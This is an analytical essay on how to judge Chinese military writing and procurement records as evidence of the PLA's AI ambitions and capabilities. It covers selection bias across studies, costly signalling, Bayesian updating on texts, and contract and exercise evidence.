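Forecasts are the most quotable parts of these writings but the least useful as evidence of capability. In one *PLA Daily* article that Takagi read, the writer recalled that London once had 300,000 horses and a serious manure problem, which disappeared when cars replaced the horses. The writer suggested that the problems of conventional war might disappear in the same way. The comparison shows the writer's confidence but has no bearing on whether a Chinese drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Other writers predicted that AI would surpass most commanders in ability, citing its scores on the American bar exam and an American biology olympiad.

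Like that evidence, many of the ideas are foreign. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, an American strategy to regain a military lead through AI and autonomy. Kania found several articles about Deep Green, a DARPA project that tried in the mid-2000s to predict the outcomes of a commander's choices. She thought the PLA had mostly adapted its terms for teamwork between people and machines from American writings, often without defining them. This creates a risk of circular reporting, in which an American analyst translates a PLA article that paraphrases an American programme and reports it in Washington as a Chinese plan.

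A borrowed idea is better evidence of capability once someone applies it. Kania found the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones, so an engineer had at least tried to design something around it.

Other statements are bids for money. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of 140 Chinese articles, opens with a passage by Wang Li of the China Electronics Technology Group. Wang predicts that AI will transform war, describes America's plans to widen its lead, and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up" through more military AI research. Wang's employer is a state-owned company that was already demonstrating drone swarms in 2016, so it stood to gain from such research. CSET studied 58 articles and found that their authors also often used the gap with America to justify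 faster investment.

Complaints are usually more informative than general calls for improvement, particularly when they are specific. A reader can learn more from a complaint that a navy keeps data on paper than from a sentence about the need to "strengthen innovation," which any officer could have written in any year.

### How the search shapes the result

| Study | What the researchers read | Period | How they selected it | What they mainly found |
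|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kania | Press, plans, articles, patents | To 2017 | No stated rule | Ambition, without consensus |
| CSET, 58 articles | Journals | 2016–2020 | AI and future weapons | Hope for AI weapons, fear for stability |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 media articles | 2017–2020 | Two terms for intelligentization | An unsettled debate |
| CSET, 59 articles | Journals | 2020–2022 | Discussion of barriers | Obstacles and fear of lagging |
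| Takagi | About 370 *PLA Daily* articles | 2023 | Every theory article | Optimism with known risks |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 100 articles | 2024–mid-2025 | 16 journals, plus news searches | Kill chains and logistics |

What these studies find depends on whether they search for articles about ambitions or obstacles. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles, so his selection guaranteed that their authors would see some. Those 59 were 45 percent of the articles he read, which suggests that doubt was common but not universal. His statement that most experts thought the United States was ahead applies to the authors he analysed, not to all 130 articles.

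His search terms also made him likely to find authors who worried about escalation, because six of the seven pairs in his appendix concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. The seventh, "weapon" with "artificial intelligence", is broad enough that it may have produced most of the articles. The appendix lists 威慑, which means "deterrence", as the Chinese for "nuclear weapons", so either the table contains a misprint or two of the searches were duplicates.

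RAND's survey shows the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues reported that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation, political instability, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and called these potential "blind spots". But most of the 16 journals they surveyed are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*. Their articles cover subjects like guidance and route planning, and articles in an American engineering journal would probably neglect the same risks.

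Other evidence supports this. Takagi found discussion of unintended escalation and loss of control in *PLA Daily* only a year before RAND's sample begins. RAND itself quotes PLA researchers warning that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites a 2024 article on how military AI changes the balance between offence and defence, from a strategy journal that RAND did not include. Wang and colleagues explained the silence by suggesting that PLA researchers may not be interested, may publish such work only in restricted journals, or may leave the subject to civilians, but the choice of journals should probably be considered first.

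The same caution applies to the emphasis on kill chains. Wang and colleagues took the match between the articles they studied and the PLA's stated goals as a sign that their sample was representative, but articles in weapons journals would probably match those goals even if the sample were unrepresentative. Many of the journals didn't offer full texts online, so for some articles the researchers had only an abstract, where authors tend to present results and leave the difficulties for the full text.

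Takagi's approach is the easiest to defend because he read everything in one category and can report his results as a share of a known total. But he covered only one newspaper for one year. Repeating his count for earlier years has become harder. Tang noticed in May 2026 that *PLA Daily* had changed its website so that general readers could open only pages from 2026. Older articles still appear in searches, but without their full text.

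### The delay between writing and fielding

The articles Bresnick studied came out between 2020 and 2022, and his study appeared in June 2024. Nearly all the articles predate the American chip export controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November. The writers described AI as "weak" and suited only to narrow tasks with clear boundaries. That was fair at the time but is a poor description of AI in 2026. Their complaint that China lacks combat data holds up much better, because China has not fought a war since.

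The delay between an idea and a weapon is longer and harder to measure. CASIC, a Chinese missile manufacturer, was interested in "missile intelligentization" by the early 2000s, according to Kania. More than a decade later, one of its designers was still saying that "our future cruise missiles" would have a very high level of AI. The company may have made progress that it kept secret, or the idea may have been difficult to carry out, and the published remarks are consistent with both explanations.

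Publicity is a poor guide to what units already have. Wang and colleagues noticed that Chinese media usually cover AI in logistics in more depth than AI in weapons or tactics. A smart warehouse might appear on the evening news while a targeting system already in use goes unreported, so the coverage doesn't show which came first.

Wang and colleagues end by asking how often ideas from PLA journals reach deployed forces, and whether the journals give reliable early warning of what the PLA will field. They recommend tracking field tests and exercises to find out. Until someone does, nobody can say whether an article on drone swarms is five years ahead of the equipment, fifteen years ahead, or behind it.

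### Is PLA self-criticism candid?

Complaints about AI in PLA writings continue a much older habit of self-criticism. Blasko (2019) argued in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* that official military and Party media contain a large body of evidence, most of it untranslated, that China's leaders see serious shortcomings in their forces. Leaders summarize these criticisms in numbered slogans. The best known, the "five incapables", refers to officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises.

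Blasko told Congress's US-China commission that Chinese media spell out such slogans in full when they are new and later print only the short forms, which readers who don't know them may take for "boilerplate fluff". The Pentagon, in its 2023 report on Chinese military power, as quoted by Taipei Times (2023), judged that the self-assessments "represent genuine anxieties" and would probably speed up modernization. On that view, a commander who repeats a slogan is taking part in an improvement campaign, whether or not he believes it describes his own unit.

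Self-criticism can also be a request for resources. Jamestown Foundation's *The Pentagon-PLA Disconnect* quotes a 2006 complaint in the army's newspaper that military modernization would be short of funds "for the long run". The sensor-industry official in Bresnick's sample described Chinese sensors as poor, then asked for a policy that would fund the companies making them. He may well have been right about the sensors, but he also represented their makers.

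These motives can coexist, so a complaint should be judged partly by what its author risked in making it. The Dalian authors' complaint looks candid because they criticised how their own military kept records, gave a detail that colleagues could check, and suggested a remedy that wouldn't enrich a supplier. The sensor official's claim needs a second source, such as a foreign comparison of the products. A bare mention of the "five incapables" shows only that the campaign was still running.

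Blasko, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, recommends comparing the PLA's self-criticism with what it does and refrains from doing, because the self-assessments are subjective and impossible to measure. He adds that Chinese leaders won't show such doubts in public meetings with foreigners. That makes writing for a Chinese military audience more credible on weaknesses than a speech at an international forum.

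Analysts sometimes go further and claim that the PLA sees AI as a cure for these failings. According to Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for missing combat experience. Kania had thought it might appeal to the PLA as a way around its personnel problems. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for such proposals, but none of the 52 articles they reviewed suggested using AI to compensate for failings like the "five incapables". The idea is still plausible, and PLA authors do hope that AI will make training more realistic. However, the authors Bresnick studied noticed that the PLA's lack of combat experience, which makes AI attractive, also leaves it without combat data to train AI on.

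### Controlling the enemy's mind

The most speculative idea in this literature is that AI will let an army win by controlling how its enemy thinks. Kania mentioned an early form of it in a single sentence in 2017, writing that AI and big data might "potentially" allow psychological warfare that profiles individuals and shapes their emotions and behaviour.

By 2021 the idea had become central to some accounts. Bassler and Noon wrote that intelligentization would aim "above all" at advantages in psychological warfare. In the "cognitive confrontation" they described, PLA leaders would dominate opposing commanders by making better and faster decisions. This differs from mind control, since a commander who keeps falling behind may well become demoralized without anyone tampering with his thoughts.

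A paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Defense made the boldest claim, defining intelligentized warfare as a concept focused on human cognition that Beijing intends to use to take control of Taiwan without a conventional war. The paper also observed that few studies of intelligentized warfare dealt with its cognitive side, and presented this as a gap in the research. It could equally mean that Chinese authors usually write about something else.

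Later reviews support the second reading. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that much of what authors described as cognitive warfare was an attack on the enemy's data, algorithms and computers, which would mislead people by making their machines give them wrong information. Authors also expected cognitive warfare to grow in importance, and some hoped it would sap an enemy's will and bring victory without fighting. Of the 132 articles on AI in Takagi's count for 2023, 14 discussed cognitive operations and almost three times as many discussed decision-making.

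The methods Takagi summarizes are also fairly practical. The articles describe disinformation, faked videos and messages tailored to a person's browsing history, and they include a comparison with how Western companies target advertisements. Some mention brain-computer interfaces as a future technology. Wang and colleagues left most of this subject to earlier RAND studies, but they list AI for propaganda and influence operations among the things to watch and note that the PLA has already written a lot about it.

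PLA writing therefore does include the idea, as a modest plan to deceive and demoralise people more efficiently. Generative AI has since made such a plan much easier to carry out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quotes Josh Baughman of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, who reviewed PLA articles on the subject in 2023. Baughman said that flooding a country with fake news and videos was "something they can do today". He was describing what the software allowed, and none of these articles can show whether such a flood would change what people in Taiwan believe.

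## What the texts can show about intent and capability

When a PLA professor writes that drone swarms will overwhelm an enemy fleet, the article is some evidence that the PLA wants such swarms and much weaker evidence that it has them. Many disputes over Chinese military texts come from failing to separate claims about intent from claims about capability.

### The case that the texts reveal intent

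Much of this writing has a practical use inside China. Leaders who want millions of soldiers and officials to work towards a goal have to tell them what it is. Joel Wuthnow, who compared the editions of the PLA's strategy textbook, pointed out in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* that official documents clarify the Party's priorities and help coordinate action across the Party and the state. If the State Council hadn't meant its 2017 plan, it would have misled the ministries and provinces it had just ordered to carry the plan out.

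China's interest in military AI has also lasted. Xi called for intelligentization in 2017 and was still calling for it in 2023. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026), the PLA's 2027 benchmark includes progress on intelligentization, and its 2035 goal requires a force that can use technologies like AI to control the flow of information in war.

Officers' careers can depend on such goals, at least officially. In January 2026 Xi removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. Military and Party newspapers accused both men of corruption, undermining the Party's control, and impeding the 2027 goals. Some foreign analysts think the real motive was political, but even so, the leadership thought it worthwhile to accuse them of obstructing a published goal.

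Earlier PLA writing has also foreshadowed real programmes. The best-documented case doesn't involve AI. *Science of Campaigns*, a textbook published by the National Defense University's press in 2006, describes a "joint island landing campaign" that Tirk reads as an invasion of Taiwan. Since 2020 the PLA has used more civilian ferries in amphibious training. It has since experimented with civilian landing craft and begun buying equipment for such a landing, including special barges that can move follow-on forces to a captured beach.

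The textbook showed that the PLA was studying a full landing, the kind of operation that needs ferries and barges. The link between the book and the barges is an inference, and it was already well known in 2006 that Beijing wanted Taiwan.

The case also shows how easily someone testing a text can check the wrong evidence. In 2019 Wuthnow compared Beijing's threats against Taiwan with its shipbuilding, which did not then seem designed to support a major landing. He cited the Pentagon, which had found no sign of a significant expansion of the PLA's landing fleet. Both were right about the landing ships, but a year later the PLA turned to civilian ferries. A reader who had concluded from the shipbuilding that the talk of landings was empty would have overlooked the ferries.

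### The case that they are cheap talk

CSET's remark that high-level plans are "poor indicators of AI development in practice" is about progress, and the State Council's mixed record on its own targets supports it. A plan can still be evidence of what its authors wanted, unless they could have published it just as easily without meaning it.

In the Asan Forum essay, Wuthnow cautions that Party documents also serve to mark a leader's dominance, advertise the Party's achievements and satisfy nationalists at home. The Party's 2017 congress report, for example, referred to "the resolve, the confidence, and the ability" to defeat Taiwanese independence. The drafters may have wanted to deter politicians in Taiwan and reassure nationalists in China, which would have given them reason to claim the "ability" whether or not China had it.

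Official goals can also be too vague to reveal much. The Party wants "world-class forces" by mid-century, a phrase that could mean modern weapons, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or global reach. Wuthnow suspects that even senior officials may not know which. "Intelligentized" is no clearer, since most PLA writers who use the term don't define it.

Intentions also change. Wuthnow observes that almost nobody in 1975 could have predicted China's goals for 1985, because Deng Xiaoping's reforms began in 1978. The PLA's goals for 2035 and 2049 could change just as unpredictably under a different leader.

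Some statements are false, and a speaker's authority does not guarantee honesty. In 2015 Xi, China's top leader, pledged that China would not militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed that it was doing so.

A statement that the speaker could go back on without penalty can still be informative when the speaker wants the listener to get the right idea. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other about which side they will take, because neither wants a crash. Similarly, a headquarters wants its own units to understand it, and a military buyer wants its supplier to. Rivals don't share that interest. Xi made his Spratly pledge to foreigners, whereas the State Council addressed its 2017 plan to its own subordinates.

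Foreigners therefore learn most from China's domestic documents when these are written without foreign readers in mind. Such documents are becoming less common. Tirk reports that the PLA's academic publications have become less forthright and harder for outsiders to obtain. The texts that remain public may increasingly be those the PLA is content for foreigners to read.

### Which statements are costly

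A statement is stronger evidence if making it falsely would be harder or more damaging to the speaker. Expense alone doesn't make a display strong evidence. China's military parade in September 2025 must have been expensive, but it would have cost about as much if the drones on display couldn't navigate by themselves.

| Statement | What it costs the author if it is false or empty |
|---|---|
| An essay predicting that AI will transform war | Almost nothing, especially if the prediction has no date |
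| A promise to foreign governments | Embarrassment, if they find out |
| An order to military units | Time spent training for the wrong task |
| A request for bids, with a budget and a deadline | Staff time, and perhaps money for something the unit doesn't need |
| An officer's complaint about his own service | Possible damage to his career, and contradiction by colleagues who know the facts |

Bresnick relied on the last kind of cost in CSET's study of 59 articles on obstacles to military AI. He also argued that the authors were unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose because they were writing for other Chinese experts. But he acknowledged that self-censorship could shape the articles and that censors could remove whole publications.

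Even an expensive commitment may not reflect a plan made by China's top leaders. Wuthnow suggests that the Chinese navy has emphasised long-range missions partly because they justify expensive ships, as it competes with the other services for money. An order for AI equipment could similarly reflect one service's budget interests. It would still be evidence of intent, but perhaps the service's rather than Xi's.

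### How far a text should change an estimate of capability

A text is evidence of a capability only to the extent that someone would be more likely to write it if the capability existed. Readers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to calculate how much a text should change their estimate that the capability exists. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the PLA has fielded software that finds targets in drone video, and then reads an article in *PLA Daily* praising such software. The analyst puts the chance of such an article at 90 percent if the PLA has fielded the software and 80 percent if it hasn't, because military newspapers praise new technology in either case.

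In 100 situations like this one, the PLA would have the software in 20, and 18 of those would produce an article. It would not have the software in the other 80, but 64 of those would also produce an article. The analyst would therefore see 82 articles, 18 of them about software that is in use. That is 22 percent, barely more than the 20 percent estimated before seeing an article.

The same calculation works for a complaint that units lack the software, and for a record showing that a supplier delivered it.

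| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if fielded | Chance of seeing it if not | Fielded cases among those with the evidence | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article praising the system | 0.9 | 0.8 | 18 of 82 | 22% |
| Article complaining of its absence | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 of 52 | about 8% |
| Delivery record | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 of 16 | 75% |

A text's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the PLA has the software than if it doesn't. An article praising the software is almost certain to appear if the software is in use, but it is weak evidence because it is almost as likely to appear if the software doesn't exist. The delivery record is less certain to appear, but it is stronger evidence because it is 12 times as likely to appear if the PLA has the software as if it doesn't.

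Reading more articles helps much less if the journalists did not write independently. If ten journalists independently chose to praise the software, the estimate would rise to about 45 percent. If all ten were following the same editorial line, the nine articles after the first would add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay close to 22 percent.

A complaint is also weaker evidence if the writer might not know whether the capability exists. Suppose the software is secret, so that an officer would complain of its absence half the time even if another unit had it. The complaint would then lower the estimate only to about 17 percent. Complaints about everyday conditions, such as the Dalian Naval Academy's remarks about records kept on paper, are more reliable in this respect because ordinary officers can see the problem themselves.

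Failing to find a delivery record is also evidence, and with the numbers in the table it would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 10. But if the PLA hid nearly all such deliveries, finding no record would barely change the estimate.

An analyst who found both the delivery record and the complaint, and treated them as independent, would end up at 50 percent. The analyst would do better to ask whether both are true, since a supplier may have delivered software that the units can't get to work. In that case, the PLA owns the system but doesn't have the capability.

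Analysts seldom know these probabilities, but writing down rough estimates still shows where two analysts disagree. For instance, an analyst who treats a famous general's essay on AI as strong evidence of a secret programme has to explain why the general probably wouldn't have written it if there were no programme.

### Contracts and requests for bids

Procurement records come closer to the delivery record in the example. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET observed that most studies of military AI focus on what states hope to do rather than what they can do now. It collected more than 66,000 procurement records published by PLA units and state-owned defence companies in 2020, and analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November of that year involved AI or autonomy.

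The PLA seemed most interested in AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, waging information warfare, and helping uncrewed vehicles navigate and recognise targets. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 percent appeared on American export control or sanctions lists.

The research is also a useful check on the PLA's essays, which alone might have led a reader to expect more restraint. Some officers had expressed serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. But military laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control, which such weapons could use.

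A contract is much stronger evidence than an essay, because a buyer has agreed to pay and a supplier to deliver. But the equipment may arrive late, work badly or sit unused. CSET credited the PLA with "extraordinary progress in procuring" AI systems, but added that it remained to be seen how AI might change the regional military balance.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), by Probasco and colleagues, covers an earlier step in the process, drawing on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. One buyer wanted to predict the course of political events from news and other public data. Others asked for tools to make deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), detect ships and submarines, or lure network intruders into revealing their methods.

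These notices are good evidence of intent because the buyers wanted companies to understand them and had to be specific to get a useful bid. Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the PLA was trying out many ideas and didn't expect every one to succeed.

But a request for proposals also shows what the buyer wants. One buyer asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, probably because it didn't already have one that worked well. The request is therefore evidence that the PLA will field such a system later and, if anything, that the buyer lacked one at the time.

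The total of 9,000 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing. When Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether a cyber operations project involved AI, they tended to include it. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and they had no access to any classified requests. The notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check them.

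The main limit, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, is that the notices don't show whether the requests "produced workable solutions that were adopted".

Notices of awarded contracts are one step closer to actual use than requests are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 of them from the same two years. According to CSET's summary, established defence companies and institutes won the most work, but newer vendors and research institutions also seemed to play an important part. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not show that about a third of the projects went ahead, because a single purchase can produce several notices before anyone wins the contract, and the PLA may not publish every award.

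Even these records need checking, because a company that lied to win a contract may not be able to deliver what it promised. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA banned an IT company in Shanxi province from military procurement for a year because it submitted falsified bidding materials, and calls such violations "common enough".

### Parades, exercises and military units

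Wuthnow recommends comparing what Chinese leaders say with what they build and what they do. Wirth similarly checks official and semi-official texts against debates over doctrine and developments in the forces. But part of his evidence is Chinese-language media coverage of exercises, which is also written for particular audiences. Satellite images or foreign observers give a more independent check.

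Displays mainly show that an object exists. At the September 2025 parade, the PLA presented uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. Spectators could see their size and shape but not how well their software worked. Bresnick and colleagues concede that state media reports may oversell autonomous vehicles.

Exercises show more, because people have to operate the equipment together. In 2024 the PLA took part in the Peace Unity exercise in Tanzania, where its new Information Support Force set up networks to connect command posts with a headquarters in China. Tirk treats this as valuable experience of working far from home. The force practiced informatization, which AI-assisted command would depend on, but did not test AI. The PLA's larger exercises around Taiwan are more complex but often scripted, so commanders may know in advance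 what they will face.

A permanent unit is even stronger evidence, since the PLA has to give it a base, people and a budget. Tirk points to an air force brigade near Taiwan that has for several years operated old fighter jets converted to fly without pilots. Their limited range suggests that the PLA intends them for use over Taiwan. The brigade shows that the PLA has fielded uncrewed combat aircraft, but not how much they can do autonomously, because an old jet can fly a programmed route or be flown remotely without any AI.

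### Can the PLA use the AI it buys?

Buying AI is easier than reorganising an army to use it. In an article for CEPA, Bresnick wrote that China still depended on foreign chips for its most advanced AI and that it was unclear whether the PLA had enough people with the right technical skills. He added that centralised decision-making might keep the PLA from making good use of software that advises commanders.

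To illustrate Bresnick's last point, suppose the software recommends moving a missile battery within two minutes. If the battery's commander needs approval from two higher headquarters, most of the advantage of a fast recommendation disappears. Wirth describes a culture in which concentrating power in Xi's hands encourages officers at every level to pass decisions upwards.

But AI could also suit a centralised army. A commander with good software might supervise many distant units directly, without trusting the officers in between. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership may turn to AI-enabled command partly to bypass disloyal ones. So the PLA's organisational problems may both make AI harder to use and give the PLA a reason to want it.

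AI wouldn't remove those problems if its data came from the same officers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders. A system trained on their reports would probably give flattering advice too. Taking data directly from sensors would avoid some of this, but sensors can't measure morale or the quality of training.

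By March 2026, Bresnick and two colleagues had written a much more confident account, *China's AI Arsenal*. They wrote that "the PLA is delivering" on its ambitions for AI, and argued that cheap, rapid experiments would help the PLA learn even when individual systems failed. They still expected trouble with training drone operators, keeping friendly drones from destroying one another, and obtaining military data that isn't available on the internet.

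"Delivering" is too strong for the evidence in the essay. The sentences that follow describe drone swarms the PLA is developing and robots it has asked companies to build, rather than systems in service. A month earlier, the same three researchers had written in the *Wish List* that they couldn't establish how far the PLA was adopting these technologies. Both publications rely largely on procurement requests, so they differ mostly in how confidently they are worded.

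The 2026 evidence answers part of Bresnick's earlier case. Small contracts and short deadlines suggest that PLA buyers have found a way to experiment with commercial technology. They are less open to new companies, because many requests exclude those that have operated for less than three years. The evidence does not show that junior commanders have gained more authority to act, or that headquarters staff know when to distrust a machine's advice. The PLA could therefore be getting much better at buying AI while its command culture hardly changes.

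In *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), Bresnick called the question of which country is ahead "pretty much impossible to figure out" and said it was very hard to answer even with classified information.

### The wider dispute over the PLA's effectiveness

The argument about AI is part of a larger one over whether the PLA can fight a modern war. Some sceptics argue that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Party in power, and that corruption and political indoctrination have made it ineffective. Others think it could already take Taiwan against American resistance. Tirk rejects both views and argues that the PLA is now built mainly to fight foreign wars but hasn't reached its 2027 benchmark.

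Tirk's best evidence is military construction that is expensive and of little use for keeping order at home. The army's training base at Zhurihe has a mock-up of Taiwan's presidential office building. A newer site, on an island off the Chinese coast, lets crews practise bringing amphibious vehicles ashore and advancing through obstacles towards a village with trenches and multistorey buildings. The air force has more than doubled its number of hardened aircraft shelters, which protect planes from attack. Meanwhile, the People's Armed Police, a separate force, has taken over more of the work of suppressing unrest.

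Tirk also corrects a statistic that sceptics often use, a 60/40 split between military and political training. The figure comes from a source on the initial training of enlisted recruits, so it doesn't describe how trained units spend their time.

All this is strong evidence of what the PLA is preparing for, but weaker evidence of how well it would perform. Satellite images of a mock village don't show whether the troops who attack it coordinate with the air force. Tirk also writes that the purge of senior generals will probably make large joint operations harder to lead, but not reduce the ability of ordinary units to fight. Because Xi has removed so many commanders, Tirk doubts that Xi expects the PLA to meet every requirement for 2027.

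Very little of Tirk's evidence concerns AI. A military could land troops competently with hardly any AI, or have excellent software and still fail to coordinate its ships. The two disputes overlap mainly on joint command. If the army, navy and air force won't share information, software for combining their data will have little to combine.

### The cost of each mistake

Exaggerating China's military AI capability can help to increase it, because an American programme built in response can give Chinese experts a new argument for more spending. CSET advised the United States against rushing into an arms race and gave the example of a surveillance system that could autonomously track China's mobile missile launchers. Washington might see such a system as a sensible precaution, but Chinese leaders could fear losing their ability to retaliate and become more willing to fire early in a crisis.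 CSET also admitted that China might not slow down even if the United States held back.

Dismissing a threat because the texts about it sound grandiose is also a mistake, since an army that publishes absurd predictions can still buy software that works. In the example above, an article praising the software raised the estimate from 20 percent to 22. A reader who finds the article absurd and lowers the estimate to 5 percent has treated weak evidence for the system as strong evidence against it.

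Old assumptions about China can have a similar effect. A reader who still thinks of Chinese engineers as imitators may dismiss a claim of originality without checking it. *China's Military Is Now Leading* (Roggeveen, 2026) describes China moving from imitating Western technology to leading in several fields, including military innovation. But a country can lead in some military technologies without leading in military AI, and the equipment China parades can't show whether it leads in military AI.

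Tirk argues that misjudging the PLA would do far more harm in a crisis than preparing for it would do now. This can be a good reason to prepare for something unlikely. If, for illustration, being caught unprepared were ten times as bad as preparing needlessly, preparation would be worthwhile whenever the probability of needing it was above about 9 percent.

At an estimate of 20 percent, a planner should prepare, and the newspaper article that raises the estimate to 22 percent doesn't change that. The complaint that lowers it to 8 percent does change the decision, so the planner should look harder for complaints than for praise. The harm from being unprepared is great enough to justify acting on a low estimate, but it is no reason to report a higher one. If preparing would provoke China into building the system, needless preparation would do more harm, and the planner should require better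 evidence first.
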